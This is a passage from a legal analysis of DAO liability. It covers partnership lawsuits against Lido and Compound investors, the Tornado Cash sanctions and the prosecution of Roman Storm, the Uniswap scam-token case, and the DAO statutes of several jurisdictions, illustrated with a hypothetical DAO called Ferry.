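| Robot Ventures | An unknown part of a sale of 30 million LDO | None, though a co-founder had praised Lido | Dismissed |

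Samuels wanted Judge Chhabria to infer that Robot Ventures had behaved like the other firms, since Lido had chosen it as a partner for similar reasons. Chhabria refused because the complaint described nothing Robot Ventures had done beyond buying tokens. Samuels may ask to add the firm again if evidence shows it took an active part. Two of the firms argued that a partner must have ultimate control of a business. Chhabria held that the partnership as a whole must have that control, while each partner needs only a right to take part.

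This was another motion to dismiss, and Chhabria held only that Samuels had alleged enough to go on trying to prove that institutional investors were general partners in Lido. He was explicit about how little this settled, and thought that evidence might show a partnership of the founders alone, or one that included everybody who had voted or held any LDO. Lawyers have sometimes overstated the ruling. Matsumura and Hopkins, in *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, refer to "findings" that the investors were general partners, but Chhabria made no such findings.

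Even so, the ruling put pressure on the defendants. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* points out that class-action defendants often settle after losing a motion to dismiss, because the next stage is so expensive. A defendant may then pay a large sum without any court deciding that it was a partner. Davis Wright Tremaine's claim that Chhabria relied solely on the investors' intention to take an active role is less convincing, because Paradigm had allegedly contributed code and research, and Dragonfly had voted its tokens.

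### Could a forum post make someone liable?

After the Lido ruling, Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto arm, warned that any participation in a DAO, "even posting in a forum," could be enough to make members liable for what others did, according to DL News. His employer was a defendant and had an interest in presenting the ruling as alarming. But the warning should still be examined carefully, because many people who post in DAO forums have no lawyers.

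Robot Ventures is the best evidence that asking a question in a DAO's forum does not make a small token holder a partner. Robot Ventures is a professional investor that had bought Lido's tokens. Lido had publicly called it a key strategic partner, and one of the firm's co-founders had publicly praised the project. That was not enough to keep Robot Ventures in the case, so it would be odd if a stranger with 50 tokens became a partner by asking a question in the forum.

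Public comments still carry some risk after the dismissal, because Robot's were not about how to run Lido. Chhabria counted Andreessen Horowitz's opinion on Lido's priorities as evidence of participation, although he considered it alongside a $70 million purchase and a promise to take part in governance. A forum post could therefore help make someone a partner if the author also held enough tokens to act on it. Under Samuels's theory, a post adds little to a small holder's risk, because a small holder could not meaningfully steer the DAO however much they wrote.

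Jennings's criticism would have fit the bZx case better. Under the theory that Burns allowed to proceed there, owning a token is enough to make someone a partner, even if they never post or vote. The Lido ruling does not prevent another claimant from trying that theory again.

The legal scholar Goldman, in *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, identifies the weakness in Samuels's narrower theory. Every LDO token comes with a vote, and Goldman could not see how to separate the voters who are partners from those who are not. "Meaningful" participation might begin at 10 percent of the tokens or at 0.1 percent. Until a court sets the threshold, a mid-sized holder cannot tell whether she is a partner.

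### Compound and the fight over arbitration

The lawsuit over Compound, the lending service later involved in the Proposal 289 dispute, is older than Lido's but has resolved even less about partnership. Three people filed it in December 2022 after losing money on less than $100 of Compound's COMP tokens, according to The Block's *Compound DAO sued by plaintiffs who held only $100 in COMP tokens* (2022). They sought to represent other buyers as well, and alleged that Compound DAO was a general partnership that had sold unregistered securities. Blockworks' *Securities lawsuit against Compound founders, investors to proceed* lists the other defendants, who included Compound's two founders and investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, Paradigm, Polychain and Bain Capital Ventures.

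The founders and investors moved to dismiss, arguing mainly that they had not solicited the plaintiffs' purchases. According to Mondaq, they conceded for that motion that COMP was a security. Orrick, the judge in the Ooki case, let the claims proceed in September 2023. He left the exact extent of each defendant's liability for summary judgment or trial, when he would have evidence.

Andreessen Horowitz's management company answered the complaint, filed counterclaims and exchanged evidence with the plaintiffs. Twenty months into the case, it asked to move the dispute to private arbitration. The lead plaintiff, Amanda Houghton, had bought her tokens on Coinbase, whose user agreement requires arbitration. The Ninth Circuit refused the request in October 2025 (*Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy, LLC*). It held that the firm had given up any right to arbitrate by litigating for so long, and that it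 could not rely on Houghton's agreement with Coinbase, which it had not signed. The ruling is not binding precedent, and the judges did not consider whether anyone was a partner.

Donoho (2025), in *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025*, reports that in September 2025 the district court in the Lido case also found that the right to arbitrate had been lost through delay. These appear to be the latest significant rulings in both cases. If so, the Compound plaintiffs have spent four years in court and the Lido plaintiff three, and the partnership question has still not been decided on evidence.

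### When voting might break a court order

In *Kim v. DPRK* (2026), victims of North Korea with unpaid claims against its government used the partnership theory to stop a DAO from moving money. They wanted the ether that Arbitrum's council had frozen after the Kelp theft in April. Their lawyers served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO through its forum. Such a notice forbids anyone holding a debtor's property from transferring it, and a court can punish violations as contempt.

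The lawyers treated the DAO as a partnership because a notice is useful only if somebody has to obey it. A partnership can hold property and can disobey a court, and its partners may be held responsible if it does. At the time, Arbitrum's delegates were deciding whether to release the ether for the benefit of Kelp's victims. If the lawyers' theory was right, delegates who voted for the release might be helping to break the law, but voting against it would keep the money from people who had lost it in the theft.

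Judge Margaret Garnett issued an order protecting those who voted. The preliminary vote in May went ahead despite the notice. The protection was sensible because fear of contempt could otherwise have decided the vote. But it also made it less urgent to settle whether the voters are partners, since people who are safe from punishment for voting have little reason to ask a court.

The claimants also faced a separate problem of ownership. They could take North Korea's property to satisfy their claims, but a thief does not normally own what he steals. On that view, the ether still belonged to the victims of the theft, regardless of Arbitrum DAO's legal status.

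### Does liability follow control?

Claimants sue people they can identify, bring to court and collect from. In the Lido case, these were American investment firms, even though the founders had created the business. Bean helped found bZx and was plausibly a partner, but he avoided the suit because he lacked sufficient ties to California. An anonymous holder of 100 million tokens would be harder to sue than Bean or the investment firms.

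Under the theory in the Lido case, however, a claimant needs both a reachable defendant and evidence that the defendant took part. Chhabria dismissed Robot Ventures, which had a name and an address, because there was no sign that it had helped run Lido. Burns dismissed Leveragebox for similar reasons. Much of the evidence in the Lido case came from what the firms and Lido had said in public. Andreessen Horowitz's announcement that it would be active in governance helped keep it in the lawsuit. An investor with equal power could respond by voting through a wallet not publicly linked to it and saying nothing publicly about its role.

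The partnership test also depends on co-ownership, and the people who control a DAO may not own any of it. If Ferry's three big delegates hold no tokens, a court could find it hard to call them co-owners, however many decisions they make. The seven key holders may not own tokens either. The bZx theory would make someone with 50 tokens a partner, even though she owns a small part of Ferry and controls nothing. It might also exclude all ten delegates and key holders, who could have prevented a loss.

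Delegates and key holders would still be liable for their own wrongs. If a key holder carelessly let a thief copy her key, depositors could sue her for negligence without showing that she was a partner, but they would have to prove that she owed them a duty and breached it. Partnership liability appeals to claimants because they have to prove this only against the partner at fault and can then hold the other partners liable too.

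The old justification for making one partner pay for another's mistake is that partners usually choose each other, so they are better placed than a stranger to judge who is careless and to bear the loss if they judge badly. Token holders do not choose each other, which makes unlimited liability hard to defend for someone who bought 50 tokens on an exchange, though it is easier to defend for a firm that invests $70 million and promises to help govern. Such a firm has lawyers who know how the law treats an unregistered business, and it can refuse to invest until the founders register the business.

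## What can the law do when nobody can change the code?

When Judge Orrick ordered the removal of Ooki DAO's website, the companies that hosted it could take it down. But nobody could shut down the core programs of Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from, because in 2020 its developers permanently gave up their power to change them. The programs kept running after the American government sanctioned them, and after courts in the Netherlands and New York convicted two of the three founders.

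### How Tornado Cash works

Payments on Ethereum are public, so a charity that receives ether from your wallet can look up what else the wallet has paid for. Tornado Cash lets users move ether to another wallet in a way that is hard to trace. A user sends a fixed amount, such as 100 ether, to a smart contract called a pool and gets a secret key, which she can later use to withdraw 100 ether to a different wallet. If she is the pool's only depositor, anyone can connect the two wallets. If five people have each deposited 100 ether, an observer has a one in five chance of guessing who made the withdrawal, and that chance falls as more people join.

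Withdrawing costs a network fee, which a new, empty wallet can't pay, and funding that wallet from the old one would reveal the connection between them. So third parties called relayers pay the fee and keep part of the withdrawal. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, Judge Willett (2024) gives a simplified example in which the network fee is 1 ether, the relayer charges 2, and the user receives 97 of her 100.

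At first the developers could rewrite the pools. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants, after which nobody could alter or remove at least twenty of the contracts, including the pools. The developers then announced a DAO with its own governance token, TORN. The DAO's voters can start new projects and change some optional features, but they can't change the pools.

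People still ran much of what surrounded the pools. Someone had to maintain the website, tornado.cash. Relayers signed up by staking TORN in a registry, a contract that people could still change. On most relayed withdrawals, the registry charged the relayer a fee and paid it to holders who had locked up their TORN to vote, which most holders never did. Users could also skip the relayers and use a pool directly.

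### Why the sanctions failed in court

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, which banned Americans from dealing with it. According to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, OFAC had concluded that the service helped launder more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea. A revised listing that November covered 53 Ethereum addresses. OFAC treated Tornado Cash as an organization run through its DAO, and the smart contracts as that organization's property.

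Six users sued the Treasury, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. One had used Tornado Cash for a donation to Ukraine's war effort because he feared that Russian hackers would otherwise trace it to him. In August 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas (2023) ruled for the Treasury. The court compared the pools to a vending machine, whose owner makes a standing offer to anyone who puts in money.

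The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that decision in November 2024. The sanctions statute dates from 1977 and lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges therefore had to decide whether the pools were property at all, and Willett reasoned as follows:

1. Something is property only if someone can own it, and an owner can normally keep other people out.
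2. Nobody can change the pools, remove them or stop anyone from using them, so nobody can own them.
3. OFAC's regulations count contracts as property, but a contract needs two parties, and a pool has no operator on the other side. The owner of a vending machine can unplug it. Nobody can unplug the pools.
4. The regulations also count services as property, but a service takes human effort. A pool is a tool that people use.

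Willett also noted that the sanctions had not stopped North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money, so the ban mainly affected people who obey American law.

The Treasury argued that Tornado Cash profited from the pools. Willett answered that any fees came from the registry, and that the record did not show the organization receiving them. The distinction is narrow, since the registry would earn nothing if nobody used the pools. But the ruling depended on ownership, and a business can profit from something it doesn't own, as a café does from a public beach.

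The decision covers only contracts that nobody can change. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* that many DAOs keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would probably not protect them. It would not protect Ferry, whose key holders can replace its lending contract. The judges did not decide whether Tornado Cash was an organization that OFAC could sanction. Willett acknowledged "the real-world downsides of certain uncontrollable technology" but held that only Congress could update the statute.

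The Treasury then tried to limit its defeat by asking for a judgment covering only the unchangeable contracts, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group. On 21 March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, as it told the trial court in a *Notice* (2025). In the same update, OFAC (2025) kept sanctions on one individual, who, unlike a pool, can own property that the government can freeze. The users' side argued that delisting was not enough. In April a Texas federal judge permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing the old sanctions, according to *Feds Barred From Reviving 'Unlawful' Tornado Cash Sanctions* (Keely, 2025).

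### The case against Roman Storm

The government had more success against a person. Roman Storm, one of the founders, lived in Washington State, and prosecutors in New York charged him with three counts of conspiracy. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) says the central question was whether developers can be criminally liable for what other people do with their software. After a four-week trial, the jury gave only a partial answer on 6 August 2025. The counts below follow the verdict form as reported in Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025).

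| Count | Conspiracy to | Verdict | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launder money | Jury deadlocked | Retrial set for April 2027 |
| 2 | Run an unlicensed money transmitting business | Guilty, with a maximum of five years in prison | Storm's request for acquittal undecided |
| 3 | Violate sanctions | Jury deadlocked | Retrial set for April 2027 |

Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial* wrongly reports that the jury acquitted him of the sanctions charge. The jury deadlocked on that charge and, unlike an acquittal, a deadlock does not prevent a retrial.

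In *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said that Storm and his partners built the service's core features, paid for critical infrastructure, promoted the service and cashed out more than $12 million in profits. It said Storm knew that criminals had moved over $1 billion through the service, and that he carried on even after the FBI publicly blamed Lazarus for one of the largest thefts, from the Ronin blockchain. By then Storm could not have kept the stolen money out of the pools, but he could have stopped paying for the infrastructure and promoting the service.

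In September 2025, Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to overturn the conviction. His lawyers argued that the government was criminalizing open-source code and violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* describes the hearing the following April. When Failla asked whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime, prosecutor Ben Arad said it was not, but he appeared to say that merely maintaining it was. He argued that honest users' money makes criminals' money harder to trace, so serving honest users also helps launderers. Failla suggested that his comments had weakened his case.

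Arad was right about how mixing works, but his argument is too broad because it would make a criminal of anyone who maintained a popular mixer, whatever they knew about its customers. Prosecutors have a stronger case when they rely on what Storm knew about particular thefts and what he kept paying for afterwards.

Storm's lawyers also say the government had no right to try him in New York, the kind of argument that got Eisenberg's commodities convictions thrown out. To justify trying him there, prosecutors rely partly on payments to a business partner with a Manhattan bank account. The two sides also disagree about whether *Cox v. Sony*, a recent Supreme Court case about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright, applies to Storm, according to a court chronology by Inner City Press (2026). Prosecutors say it does not. Failla had still not ruled when she postponed the retrial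 to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026).

In the case of Bitcoin Fog, another mixer, prosecutors first had to show who ran the service. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction after finding the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough. Nobody doubts that Storm co-founded Tornado Cash, so the dispute in his case is whether the work he did around its unchangeable core amounted to running an illegal business.

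### Scam tokens on Uniswap

Failla had already considered a civil version of the question in *Risley v. Uniswap*. Uniswap is an exchange made of smart contracts, where anyone can offer a token for sale. People who had bought worthless tokens there could not identify the issuers, so they sued Uniswap Labs, which developed the exchange, its founder, Hayden Adams, and several investors.

Failla dismissed the case in August 2023. CryptoSlate (2026) quotes her view that the buyers wanted "a scapegoat" because the people they really sought were "unidentifiable." She also rejected claims based on Adams's tweets about the platform's safety. *Andreessen Horowitz Crypto Org Escape Scam Token Suit* reports her reasoning that investors defrauded by a listed company could not sue the stock exchange over similar tweets.

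In February 2025 the Second Circuit agreed that the federal securities claims failed. The court thought it "defies logic" to hold the developers of a smart contract liable for a stranger's misuse of it, but told Failla to consider the claims under state law. The buyers filed a new complaint, alleging that over 98 percent of the tokens traded through Uniswap's website were scams and that Uniswap had collected more than $100 million in fees from fraud. They accused Uniswap of aiding fraud and negligent misrepresentation, breaking consumer protection laws and unjustly enriching itself.

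Judge Failla dismissed all the claims on 2 March 2026. Perkins Coie's *New York District Court Dismisses Scam Token State Law Claims Against Creators* notes that the dismissal was with prejudice, so the buyers cannot file the claims again. Croke Fairchild's *Platform ≠ Participant* (2026) explains that running a neutral marketplace that never holds customers' money did not count as substantial assistance to fraud. The reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, which held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely by letting the group behind it use their services.

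Uniswap Labs won because it had not issued the tokens or held the money, and because, as Bloomberg Law's *Uniswap Labs Crypto Exchange Spared From ‘Scam Token’ Lawsuit* (2026) reports, the complaint did not sufficiently connect its acts to the buyers' losses. Lack of control decided *Van Loon*, but it does not explain this result, because the buyers said they had used Uniswap's web interface, and a company that runs a website can usually choose what to show on it. Like Uniswap Labs, Storm did not hold his users' money. The main difference is that prosecutors said he knew about particular thefts and carried on.

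### What a court can still reach

A judge who wants to make Tornado Cash less useful to thieves can address several parties, though none of them can stop the pools. A hosting company can take down the website, which would deter casual users, but someone else could publish a copy, and skilled users don't need a website. Relayers can stop working, which would leave users to pay their own network fees and risk exposing the wallets they wanted to hide. TORN holders can vote on the parts that can still be changed, and the partnership theory might make some of them liable.

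Exchanges may be the most useful place to intervene. A thief who wants dollars has to find a buyer for the ether, and large exchanges have names, addresses and customer records. They can refuse a deposit or freeze it. But courts still have to treat the exchanges fairly. Brooke Law Group (2026) announced in October that its client Kyrrex, an exchange, had won an appeal against a judgment that took 98.2 bitcoin from it, even though it had never been a party to the case.

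The owner of stolen ether cannot get it back while it remains in a Tornado Cash pool. Even if she can prove the theft and name the thief, there is nobody a court can order to release the money. Arbitrum's council could move the ether stolen from Kelp because it could replace a contract, but nobody can replace the contracts that run Tornado Cash's pools.

Code that nobody can change also puts honest users at risk. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that in December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, warned that today's computers could attack the cryptography behind Tornado Cash. Nobody can repair the pools, so the foundation could only urge users to withdraw their money, and some may never see the warning.

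### Should publishing code make someone liable?

Opponents of liability argue that it threatens free speech. A program is a text that other people can read, criticize and reuse, and its author usually can't know who will run it. If developers risk prison for strangers' crimes, cautious people will stop publishing privacy tools, and donors like the man who gave to Ukraine will have to give publicly. Opponents add that punishing the author of an unchangeable program won't stop it from running.

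This argument has had mixed results in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Government Blocking of "Tornado Cash" Cryptocurrency-Related Service Was Legal* reports that the trial judge in *Van Loon* found that the sanctions did not violate the First Amendment. OFAC had told people they could still interact with the open-source code and had banned only the mixing of money. The users did not appeal that part of the ruling, so the Fifth Circuit never considered it.

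Victims can answer that the developers chose to make their service unstoppable. Anyone building a mixer could guess that thieves would use it, and the founders made millions after giving up the means to intervene. If giving up control also ended responsibility, developers could protect themselves by choosing the most dangerous design. A carmaker that sold cars without brakes would still be responsible for them, even though it could no longer stop them. The comparison is imperfect, because missing brakes endanger every driver, whereas a mixer does what its honest users want.

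Victims also argue that developers may be the only people they can find. This argument is weaker, since being easy to find doesn't make someone responsible, and Failla was right to reject it in Uniswap's case.

The case for liability is much stronger against someone who runs a business around the code. A developer who pays for infrastructure and takes profits while knowing that some customers are thieves is doing more than publishing. Holding him liable for that need not threaten people who only write software. The harder case is a developer who releases an unstoppable program, earns nothing from it and has no further involvement. None of these courts had to decide that case, because Storm and Uniswap Labs both stayed involved.

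Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation requiring a DAO's smart contracts to "be capable of upgrade or amendment." Someone could then repair the DAO's code, but being changeable might also expose the contracts to the sanctions that Tornado Cash's pools escaped.

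## What do DAO statutes demand in return for limited liability?

To get limited liability, a DAO that registers as a company in Wyoming must use code that somebody can change. In the Bahamas, a named resident must answer for the DAO. A newer Wyoming legal form gives a group the same protection without requiring it to notify the state that it exists.

### Wyoming puts a human back in charge

Wyoming's 2021 law built on the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members. An LLC could declare itself a DAO and, according to the Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), let smart contracts run all or part of it. The original text of the Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* let organizers choose between a "member managed" DAO, run by its members, and an "algorithmically managed"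 one, run by the smart contract.

The conditions for limited liability were light. A DAO needed one member and a registered agent, a person with an address in the state who accepts court papers on its behalf. It had to publish an identifier, such as a blockchain address, for every smart contract it used to run itself. If an algorithm managed the DAO, somebody had to be able to update the code.

The manager of an algorithmically managed DAO was a program, so a judge would have had to address any order for the manager to software. The Wyoming Legislature dropped the category a year later, in *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022). The National Law Review attributes the change to a recognition that DAOs need people around their automated core. Under *§ 17-31-109* of the Wyoming Statutes, management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts. Under *§ 17-31-114*,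 a DAO must dissolve if it is no longer under the control of at least one natural person (a human being), or if it goes a year without approving a proposal or taking any action.

The 2022 act also extended the rule about changeable code to all smart contracts "utilized" by a DAO. Read literally, that covers contracts other people wrote, so a Wyoming DAO that swapped currency through an unchangeable exchange might be breaking the law. The rule helps courts, which can order a repair only if the code can be changed. But it also requires every DAO to have some way of rewriting its contracts, and thieves who gained that kind of power at Drift took $285 million.

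Wyoming kept a less noticed rule from 2021 when it rewrote its statute. If a DAO's smart contract conflicts with its articles of organization (the founding document it files with the state), the smart contract generally prevails. Suppose Ferry DAO registered in Wyoming and wrote into its articles that nobody may use a vote to take depositors' money. An attacker who won such a vote could argue that the code permitted the transfer and that the code takes priority. The DAO of 2016 had to put that priority in its own sale conditions, but a Wyoming DAO gets it by statute. The Virginia General Assembly's draft *Limited Liability Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act* (2025) would generally give priority to the written bylaws, which is the better rule for people who can read English but not code.

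### A nonprofit that need not file anything

In 2024 Wyoming added a second form, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). The bill passed the House 50 to 10 and the Senate 23 to 7, according to Blockworks. The Crypto Council for Innovation (2024), an industry group, had written to legislators that the form suited the decentralized operations of blockchain networks.

An unincorporated association is a group, such as a village choir, that has a common purpose but has not set up a company. The lawyer Byrne (2024) explains in *The Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act, Section-by-Section* that such groups don't file with the government and that they form and dissolve as their members wish. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) keeps that informality and adds the protections of a company.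 A decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA) is a legal entity separate from its members. It can own property, sue and be sued, and a judgment against it is not by itself a judgment against any member.

In return, a DUNA needs at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose. It may run a profitable business, but it can't pay dividends. It can still pay members reasonable compensation for services, including voting, and buy back their membership interests. If Ferry became a DUNA and had $1 million to spare, it could not send each holder ten cents per token, but if its rules allowed, it could spend the money buying tokens from whoever wanted to sell. The sellers would get cash, and everyone else would own a larger share of the votes. When a DUNA closes, whatever is left can also go to the members, unless its rules or other laws direct it elsewhere.

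The act requires very little that would help an outsider. Appointing an agent to receive court papers is optional, although filing the appointment costs only $5. A DUNA doesn't have to appoint an administrator or keep a list of its members. Its code may be completely unchangeable, which Wyoming forbids for a DAO that registers as an LLC. A claimant who can find neither an agent nor an administrator may serve the papers on any member, but she must then find a token holder she can identify, much as the CFTC had to with Ooki DAO.

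The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026), with a stated effective date of 1 July 2026, mostly tidies the wording of the DUNA act and leaves these gaps open.

A DUNA can form without a filing, so no state register can show how many exist. The best-known adopter is the DAO that governs Uniswap, the exchange whose developers defeated the scam-token lawsuit. The DAO had hundreds of thousands of token holders, so it easily met the membership rule. In 2025 its voters approved a plan from the Uniswap Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the exchange, to become a DUNA called DUNI. The foundation proposed the change so that the DAO could sign contracts, hire firms and pay taxes in its own name, and so that people who took part in governance would be better protected from personal liability.

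The plan set aside $16.5 million in UNI tokens for taxes and legal defence, plus $75,000 in tokens for Cowrie, a Wyoming firm that would handle administration. Nearly all of the cost therefore came from obligations the DAO might have owed anyway or lawsuits it feared, not from the legal form itself. A smaller DAO with an unpaid tax bill might reasonably decide to remain without a legal identity. Adopting a new legal form also may not cancel old debts. When a DUNA merges with another organization, for instance, the act preserves any personal liability that members had before the merger.

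### Agents, passports and a person to blame

Tennessee adopted most of Wyoming's 2021 text in 2022, including a nearly identical warning that members' rights may differ from those in other companies. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 852* still lets an amendable smart contract manage a DAO, an option that Wyoming abandoned. Unless a DAO writes its own rule, a vote needs a quorum of more than half of the membership interests entitled to vote. If each of Ferry's 10 million tokens counted as an interest, Ferry would need more than 5 million votes, nearly ten times its usual turnout, and could approve nothing until it changed the default.

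Utah's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act*, in effect since January 2024, requires more people: a registered agent, at least one organizer who is a named individual, and a legal representative to do whatever can't happen on a blockchain. Organizers can ask the state to hide the individual's name and address from the public, but the state still has them. The code must be open to inspection and must have had a security review. The DAO also has to publish a way to deliver court papers that a member or administrator can read. With that requirement in place, the CFTC would not have had to argue about serving papers through the chat box.

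Utah also does not count someone who received tokens involuntarily as a member until she takes part in governance. Some DAOs send free tokens to thousands of wallets, and under the theory in the bZx case every recipient might become a partner.

The Republic of the Marshall Islands' *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Act 2022* (2022) concentrates on who owns the DAO. Each DAO must send the registrar a report that identifies anyone with at least 25 percent of the membership interests or voting rights by name, date of birth, address, passport number and the wallets they use for the DAO. If nobody holds that much, the report must identify whoever has actual control. Few other provisions in these statutes come as close to establishing who controls a DAO. Ferry's largest delegate has 160,000 of the 1 million assigned votes, or 16 percent, so Ferry would have to identify whoever has actual control,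 probably the seven people who hold the upgrade key.

The rest of the Marshall Islands act is more accommodating. Software may manage the DAO, and the rules on formation and management don't require the code to be changeable. A governance token without economic rights is not a security under local law. But every DAO must use the same registered agent, a private company called MIDAO Directory Services, which the act names along with its postal address.

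The newest of these statutes, the Government of The Bahamas' *Decentralised Autonomous Organisations Act, 2026* (2026), is also the most demanding. The Act, which received assent in March, makes every registered DAO appoint a "responsible person" whom the authorities can hold to account for its activities. The responsible person must be a resident adult or a local company that names a human to act for it. Each year, the DAO must give the regulator evidence that its smart contracts have been audited. It must also keep a register of token holders' wallets and prevent any person or related group from holding more tokens than the regulator allows. Since ten holders together have a majority of the votes in most of the large DAOs that Pahari and colleagues examined, a strict limit would exclude many of those DAOs.

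The act lets the responsible person reject a vote that would commit the DAO to an unlawful contract or arrangement. A company director can do the same by declining to sign. But if Ferry's treasury contract carries out votes automatically, the responsible person's objection will not stop the payment unless the DAO has given him a key that can cancel it. If he fails to follow a vote, the members can remove him and the regulator can hold him personally liable, unless his refusal complied with the act.

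The table sets the main forms against the four parts of accountability.

| Form | Identification | Command | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming LLC | Registered agent; published contract identifiers | At least one human in control; all code changeable | Company's assets | Dissolution |
| Wyoming DUNA | Agent optional; no list of members needed | Administrator optional; code may be unchangeable | Association's assets | Dissolution by a court |
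| Tennessee LLC | Registered agent; published contract identifier | Software may manage if someone can amend it | Company's assets | Dissolution |
| Utah DAO | Registered agent, named organizer, legal representative | Representative acts off the blockchain | DAO's assets, plus a share from some members | Members who vote to defy a judgment may owe money |
| Marshall Islands LLC | Passport details of large owners or controllers | Software may manage | Company's assets | False ownership reports are unlawful |
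| Bahamas DAO | Responsible person; register of wallets | Responsible person may reject unlawful votes | DAO is a separate legal person | Responsible person may be liable for ignoring a vote |

Even the stricter DAO statutes mainly ensure that someone can receive legal notices, and that person often has no power over the code and no money to pay a claim.

### A foundation beside the DAO

Many DAOs register nothing and let a separate foundation or company deal with the outside world. If Ferry took this route, the arrangement would work roughly as follows:

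1. Ferry's founders set up a foundation in the Cayman Islands, where a foundation can exist without shareholders. They appoint its directors.
2. Token holders vote to send it money from the treasury.
3. The foundation rents servers, registers the trademark and signs the contract with the security firm.
4. Its bylaws tell the directors to follow token holders' votes, except where that would be illegal or would breach their duties.

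A foundation suits suppliers because it can sign contracts and hold a bank account. It can also serve a DAO that has fewer than 100 members or whose code nobody can change. But its limited liability does not cover the token holders, who are still an unregistered group that a court could treat as partners. If the foundation signs a contract on their behalf, a supplier might argue that the foundation acted as their agent and that they owe the bill.

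A foundation also adds another point of control. Arbitrum's foundation began spending tokens before the vote on them had ended, but it could not release the frozen assets that Binance wanted back. A claimant who sues a foundation like this may find that it has an address but lacks the keys to the assets. Suing the DAO is difficult for the opposite reason, because it controls the assets but has no address.

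### Does anyone need a special form?

Supporters of DAO statutes argue that registration gives victims a party to sue. It can also help when the DAO itself is the victim. Cerna's *Back to Quo Warranto* describes the confusion after Avraham Eisenberg took the money from Mango Markets. Mango's DAO had no legal personality and its token holders were hard to reach, so the authorities had to deliver legal documents through its discussion forum. A single legal entity would have been much easier to deal with.

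Critics such as the legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk see states competing for registrations without a demonstrated need. The statutes offer some support for this view. Tennessee and the Marshall Islands both borrowed heavily from Wyoming's law within two years, before anyone had much experience of how it worked, and Wyoming had already repealed part of it. The Marshall Islands promises to register a complying DAO within 30 days. But copying is normal in company law, and a state can want the fees and still write a useful statute. Uniswap's decision shows that at least one very large DAO found Wyoming's second form worth paying for.

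In 2024, the Law Commission concluded that England and Wales had no current need for a special DAO entity. It suggested looking at whether company law should make more room for technology, and whether a limited liability association for nonprofits, with flexible rules, would be useful to DAOs and other groups. This is sensible because the commission found that "DAO" does not describe any one type of arrangement. A legal form designed for all DAOs would have to suit both Ferry and a club that votes on which paintings to buy. A general nonprofit form could provide much of what Uniswap wanted without requiring the law to define a DAO.

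Cerna worries instead that a state can dissolve a registered DAO in law while its smart contracts keep running. Under Wyoming's rule about human control, for example, a DAO must dissolve if the last person in control walks away, but then nobody is left to switch off the contracts. Cerna suggests requiring identified people to keep meaningful control, and writing the code so that it responds automatically to events such as a court's decision. The first proposal is stronger, because a smart contract can't detect a ruling by itself. Someone would have to enter it, and that person could close the DAO by entering a false one.

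### Suing a DAO with an empty treasury

A lawsuit can show what registration is worth. Suppose Lena deposited $300,000 with Ferry. A thief tricks four of Ferry's key holders into giving up their keys, then takes the deposits and the whole $40 million treasury. Lena sues Ferry for negligence and wins a $300,000 judgment.

If Ferry had never registered, a California court might treat it as a general partnership. After finding the treasury empty, Lena could seek the full amount from any partner she had won a judgment against. An investment firm that held tokens and helped run Ferry would be the obvious choice.

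If Ferry is a Wyoming LLC, the lawsuit is easier to start, because an agent accepts the papers and nobody has to argue about whether Ferry legally exists. But the judgment is against a company with no money, and membership alone does not make the investment firm liable. The result is the same in Tennessee. A DUNA also protects the firm, and Lena may have to search for someone to serve. In the Marshall Islands, she might learn who controlled Ferry, but being on the registrar's list does not make anyone liable for its debts. In The Bahamas, the responsible person would have to carry out a vote to compensate her, but Ferry would have no money to pay her.

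Utah's law looks more promising. If a DAO refuses to comply with a judgment, members who voted against complying may have to pay in proportion to their share of governance rights. But this rule probably doesn't apply to Ferry, because it has no money and hasn't refused to comply.

Even if the thief had left the treasury alone, the rule might not have achieved much. Suppose Ferry's members vote on whether to pay Lena, and holders of 300,000 of its 10 million tokens defeat the proposal. On the most natural reading, those holders together owe 3 percent of the judgment, or $9,000. If a court counted only the 1 million votes that holders have assigned, they would owe $90,000. Low turnout thus lets a small group refuse a debt on everyone's behalf while limiting what that group owes. Virginia's draft has a similar rule for cases where the DAO's assets fall short, but it caps each objector's liability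 at what she contributed on the blockchain.

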